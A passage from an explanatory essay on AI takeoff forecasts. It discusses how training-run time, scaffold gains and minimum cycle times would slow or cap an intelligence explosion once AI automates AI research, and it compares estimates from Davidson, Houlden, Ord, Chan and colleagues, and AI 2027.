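Suppose each cycle has two steps, improving the software and training a new model with it. After five doublings, the AI systems improve the software twice as fast. But if the developer has used all five to make the models more capable, a training run still takes as long as before. To halve the whole cycle, the developer must also halve the training run. That takes a sixth doubling, used to train an equally capable model with half the computing power instead of a more capable model with the same amount.

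If retraining raises N from 5 to 6, progress still accelerates, but the takeoff takes about 20% longer. If it raises N from 1 to 2, the takeoff takes twice as long. Retraining therefore causes the largest proportional delay in the scenarios that would otherwise be fastest.

A developer can split an improvement in training efficiency between speed and capability. Eth and Davidson imagine a two-month training run and a 30-fold improvement in training efficiency. The developer could use a factor of three to shorten the run to about 20 days and the remaining factor of ten to train a more capable model.

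The argument depends on training runs continuing to get shorter as their efficiency improves. Davidson warns that retraining could cause a much longer delay if developers can't divide the work among enough chips. A run might also include work that better algorithms don't shorten, such as safety testing. On the other hand, he treats software improvement and retraining as happening one after the other, while a real laboratory can improve its software during a training run.

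### Takeoff times in the toy model

Davidson also built a spreadsheet model in which training time causes a much longer delay. It starts with an AI that took 100 days to train and can do all AI research, with software improving about ten times as fast as it did in early 2025. Without retraining, all the computing power used for that training run goes into research, and every better algorithm takes effect immediately. With retraining, half of the computing power goes into research and half into continuously training the AI with the latest algorithms.

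The table gives the time until software becomes infinite. Davidson expects a real takeoff to reach some limit before then. The values of r come from the simple formula.

| N | r | Without retraining | With retraining, 30-day initial run | With retraining, 100-day initial run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 1.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 1.5 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 2 | 2 | 3 months | – | 10 months |
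| 1.5 | 3 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Retraining makes the takeoff about three times as long when the initial training run lasts 100 days, and about twice as long when it lasts 30. Part of the delay comes from giving half the computing power to training. The rest arises because the AI's first 100 days of training used the old algorithms. After 60 days, each unit of training compute is four times as effective as at the start. But the AI has received the equivalent of only 30 days of new training at full power, so its total effective training has risen by 60%.

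These figures may still be too low for some kinds of improvement. The AI in the spreadsheet keeps everything it learned in the first 100 days and builds on it, but an AI with a new architecture would usually lose that learning.

The difference between a 20% delay and a threefold delay comes mostly from how long a training run takes when AI takes over all the research. The argument for a sixth doubling assumes that runs get shorter as progress speeds up, so if progress is already ten times as fast by then, a 100-day run should have shrunk to about ten days. In the spreadsheet, the run still takes 100 days at that point, as it might if full automation arrived suddenly. The results for a 30-day run fall in between.

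Gradual automation looks more likely, since AI systems already do a growing share of the work. But there is little sign that training runs are getting shorter. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) puts the longest current runs at three months or more, about the same as Davidson's figure from early 2025. It cites a 2025 forecast that runs would probably stop getting longer by around 2027, which implies that they had been getting longer. Developers have had good reasons to use efficiency gains to make models more capable instead of shortening runs, but those reasons may change once a model goes out of date within weeks. For now, the longer delays in the table are worth taking seriously.

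### Scaffold gains in the model without retraining

Davidson thinks the version without retraining suits better prompts, better tool use, programs like Auto-GPT, cheaper inference and perhaps fine-tuning. It is therefore the closest these forecasts come to modelling takeoff through scaffolds. Even so, the fastest case in the table takes more than five weeks.

It takes that long because the research still takes time even without a training run. With N at 3, the AI systems would need 35 days to double software for the first time if their number and ability stayed fixed. The whole takeoff takes a little over four times that long. To finish in three days, the first doubling would have to take about 17 hours. That is roughly 50 times as fast as Davidson assumes, and his assumed pace is already ten times that of early 2025.

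The last three days of the five-month takeoff would be as dramatic as anything Yudkowsky described. But by the time they began, software would already be about 130,000 times as good as at the start of the five months, and people would have been watching the takeoff for months.

Davidson writes that cheaper inference and post-training enhancements, which include prompts and scaffolds, could "potentially allow very fast takeoff" without retraining from scratch. But he hasn't estimated how far such improvements could go. The version without retraining assumes they have the same returns as better training algorithms.

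This looks too generous for scaffolds. Most of the measured gains from self-rewriting scaffolds levelled off. In the ELITE run that gained most from its first update, the next four added a net 5.0 points. If each update took the same amount of research, those four multiplied cumulative research by five. For r to be 1, the five points would have to represent a fivefold improvement in software. That is hard to believe, because they amount to only three more tasks out of 60, although the score was already above 80% and had little room to rise. This is only a rough check, since nobody has converted such scores into doublings of software, but it suggests that r is well below 1 for a scaffold around a fixed model.

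Suppose scaffolds could make software eight times as good before their gains ran out. With N at 3, the first three doublings would take half of the five months and leave progress twice as fast as at the start. Developers would then have to train better models for progress to accelerate further.

The same doubt affects estimates of r for AI research as a whole. Davidson and Houlden start from image recognition, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers. They make five adjustments:

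| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| More efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, scaffolds and prompts add further gains | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can't look for algorithms that suit ever larger hardware | 1.7 |
| Improvements get harder to find by the time AI does all the research | 1.2 |

The second adjustment raises r by about 45%. Without it, the other four would leave r at about 0.8, and progress would slow instead of accelerating. Davidson and Houlden warn that these enhancements may have strongly diminishing returns when the underlying model stays the same. These enhancements also include training models to reason, which has been far more productive than most scaffold changes, so a plateau in scaffolds wouldn't remove the whole 45%. But their central estimate of r is close enough to 1 that even a partial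 reduction matters.

### Cycle times that cannot shrink to zero

These formulas all treat improvement as continuous, but real systems improve in steps. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) works out what difference this makes. He calls the cycle time "generation time" and includes changes to an AI's harness among the possible loops, along with fine-tuning, better pretraining and better chips.

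Ord proves that ability can become infinite in a finite time only if two conditions hold:

- The cycle times must shrink so quickly that their sum is finite. Cycles of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year, and so on, add up to one year. Cycles of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year also get shorter, but their sum grows without limit.
- The gains from the cycles must add up to an unlimited total. They can get smaller, but not too quickly.

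Exceeding one condition doesn't make up for failing the other. If every cycle takes at least a day, ability can't become infinite by any particular date, however much each cycle adds. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that cycle times can get arbitrarily close to zero.

A loop that needs retraining fails the condition on cycle times, because training runs can get shorter but will always take some time. Scaffold edits have much shorter cycles, but if their gains keep shrinking by half or more, as they did in several experiments, the total gain is limited.

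The dates at which Davidson's model reaches infinity are therefore best read as the dates by which the model must stop applying. A fast takeoff is still possible. Suppose ability starts at 1 and each cycle adds the square of the current ability. Over five cycles, ability goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. That takes 15 months if each cycle includes a three-month training run. It could take five days with one-day cycles, but only if a day's edits add as much ability as a new model does.

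### Published forecasts

Forecasters start their clocks at slightly different points and measure different things, so their estimates are only roughly comparable.

| Forecast | Starting point | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought, N = 3 | AI does all AI research | 5 months without retraining, 10 to 16 months with it |
| *AI 2027* | AI surpasses the best human programmers | 13 months to superintelligence in every cognitive field |
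| Davidson and Houlden | AI does all AI research | About a 60% chance of more than 3 years of progress within a year, and about 20% for more than 10 years |
| Chan and colleagues | AI does all AI research | Progress ten times as fast within about 1.5 years |

*AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast from the AI Futures Project, relies less on r than on estimates of how long human researchers would need to build superhuman AI without AI's help. Davidson and Houlden equate the progress it forecasts over 13 months with about ten years of progress at recent rates. Their own model gives roughly a 20% chance of faster progress than *AI 2027* forecasts.

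Davidson and Houlden's scenario begins when AI replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. This provides 900 times as much labour, but they expect software progress to speed up only about eightfold, with a range from 2 to 32, because computing power for experiments stays the same. They let r fall as software approaches its limits, and run the model many times with values drawn from ranges they consider plausible.

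Their results depend less on recursion than the phrase "intelligence explosion" suggests. With every input at its central value, software progress starts at eight times its previous pace, peaks only about 16% above that after about three months, and then slows. The first year still contains about three years of AI progress, roughly the gap between GPT-2 and ChatGPT, but almost all of the speed comes from the initial jump in labour. The more dramatic outcomes need a higher r or a larger initial speed-up.

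This also helps explain why retraining barely affects their forecast. When they add one to N, as in the argument for a sixth doubling, no probability changes by more than about two percentage points. With r at 1.2 and p at 0.3, N is already 20, so raising it to 21 makes little difference. They also allowed for training time in their estimate of the initial speed-up. Prompts and scaffolds enter the forecast only through the adjustment that raises r.

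Chan's co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Eth and Davidson are also co-authors, so the paper isn't an independent check on their earlier work. It cites estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 from three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, then by the end of the 1.5 years, progress that takes a year at today's pace would take about five weeks.

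That calculation leaves out training time, which Chan and colleagues discuss separately. They say there is no direct evidence of how much it would slow progress. They suggest that developers might avoid this delay by training more efficiently or by repeatedly improving the same model after training, but consider it unclear how far either approach can go. They want governments to consider requiring laboratories to report how much training runs and experiments delay their research, and the spending data needed to estimate r better.
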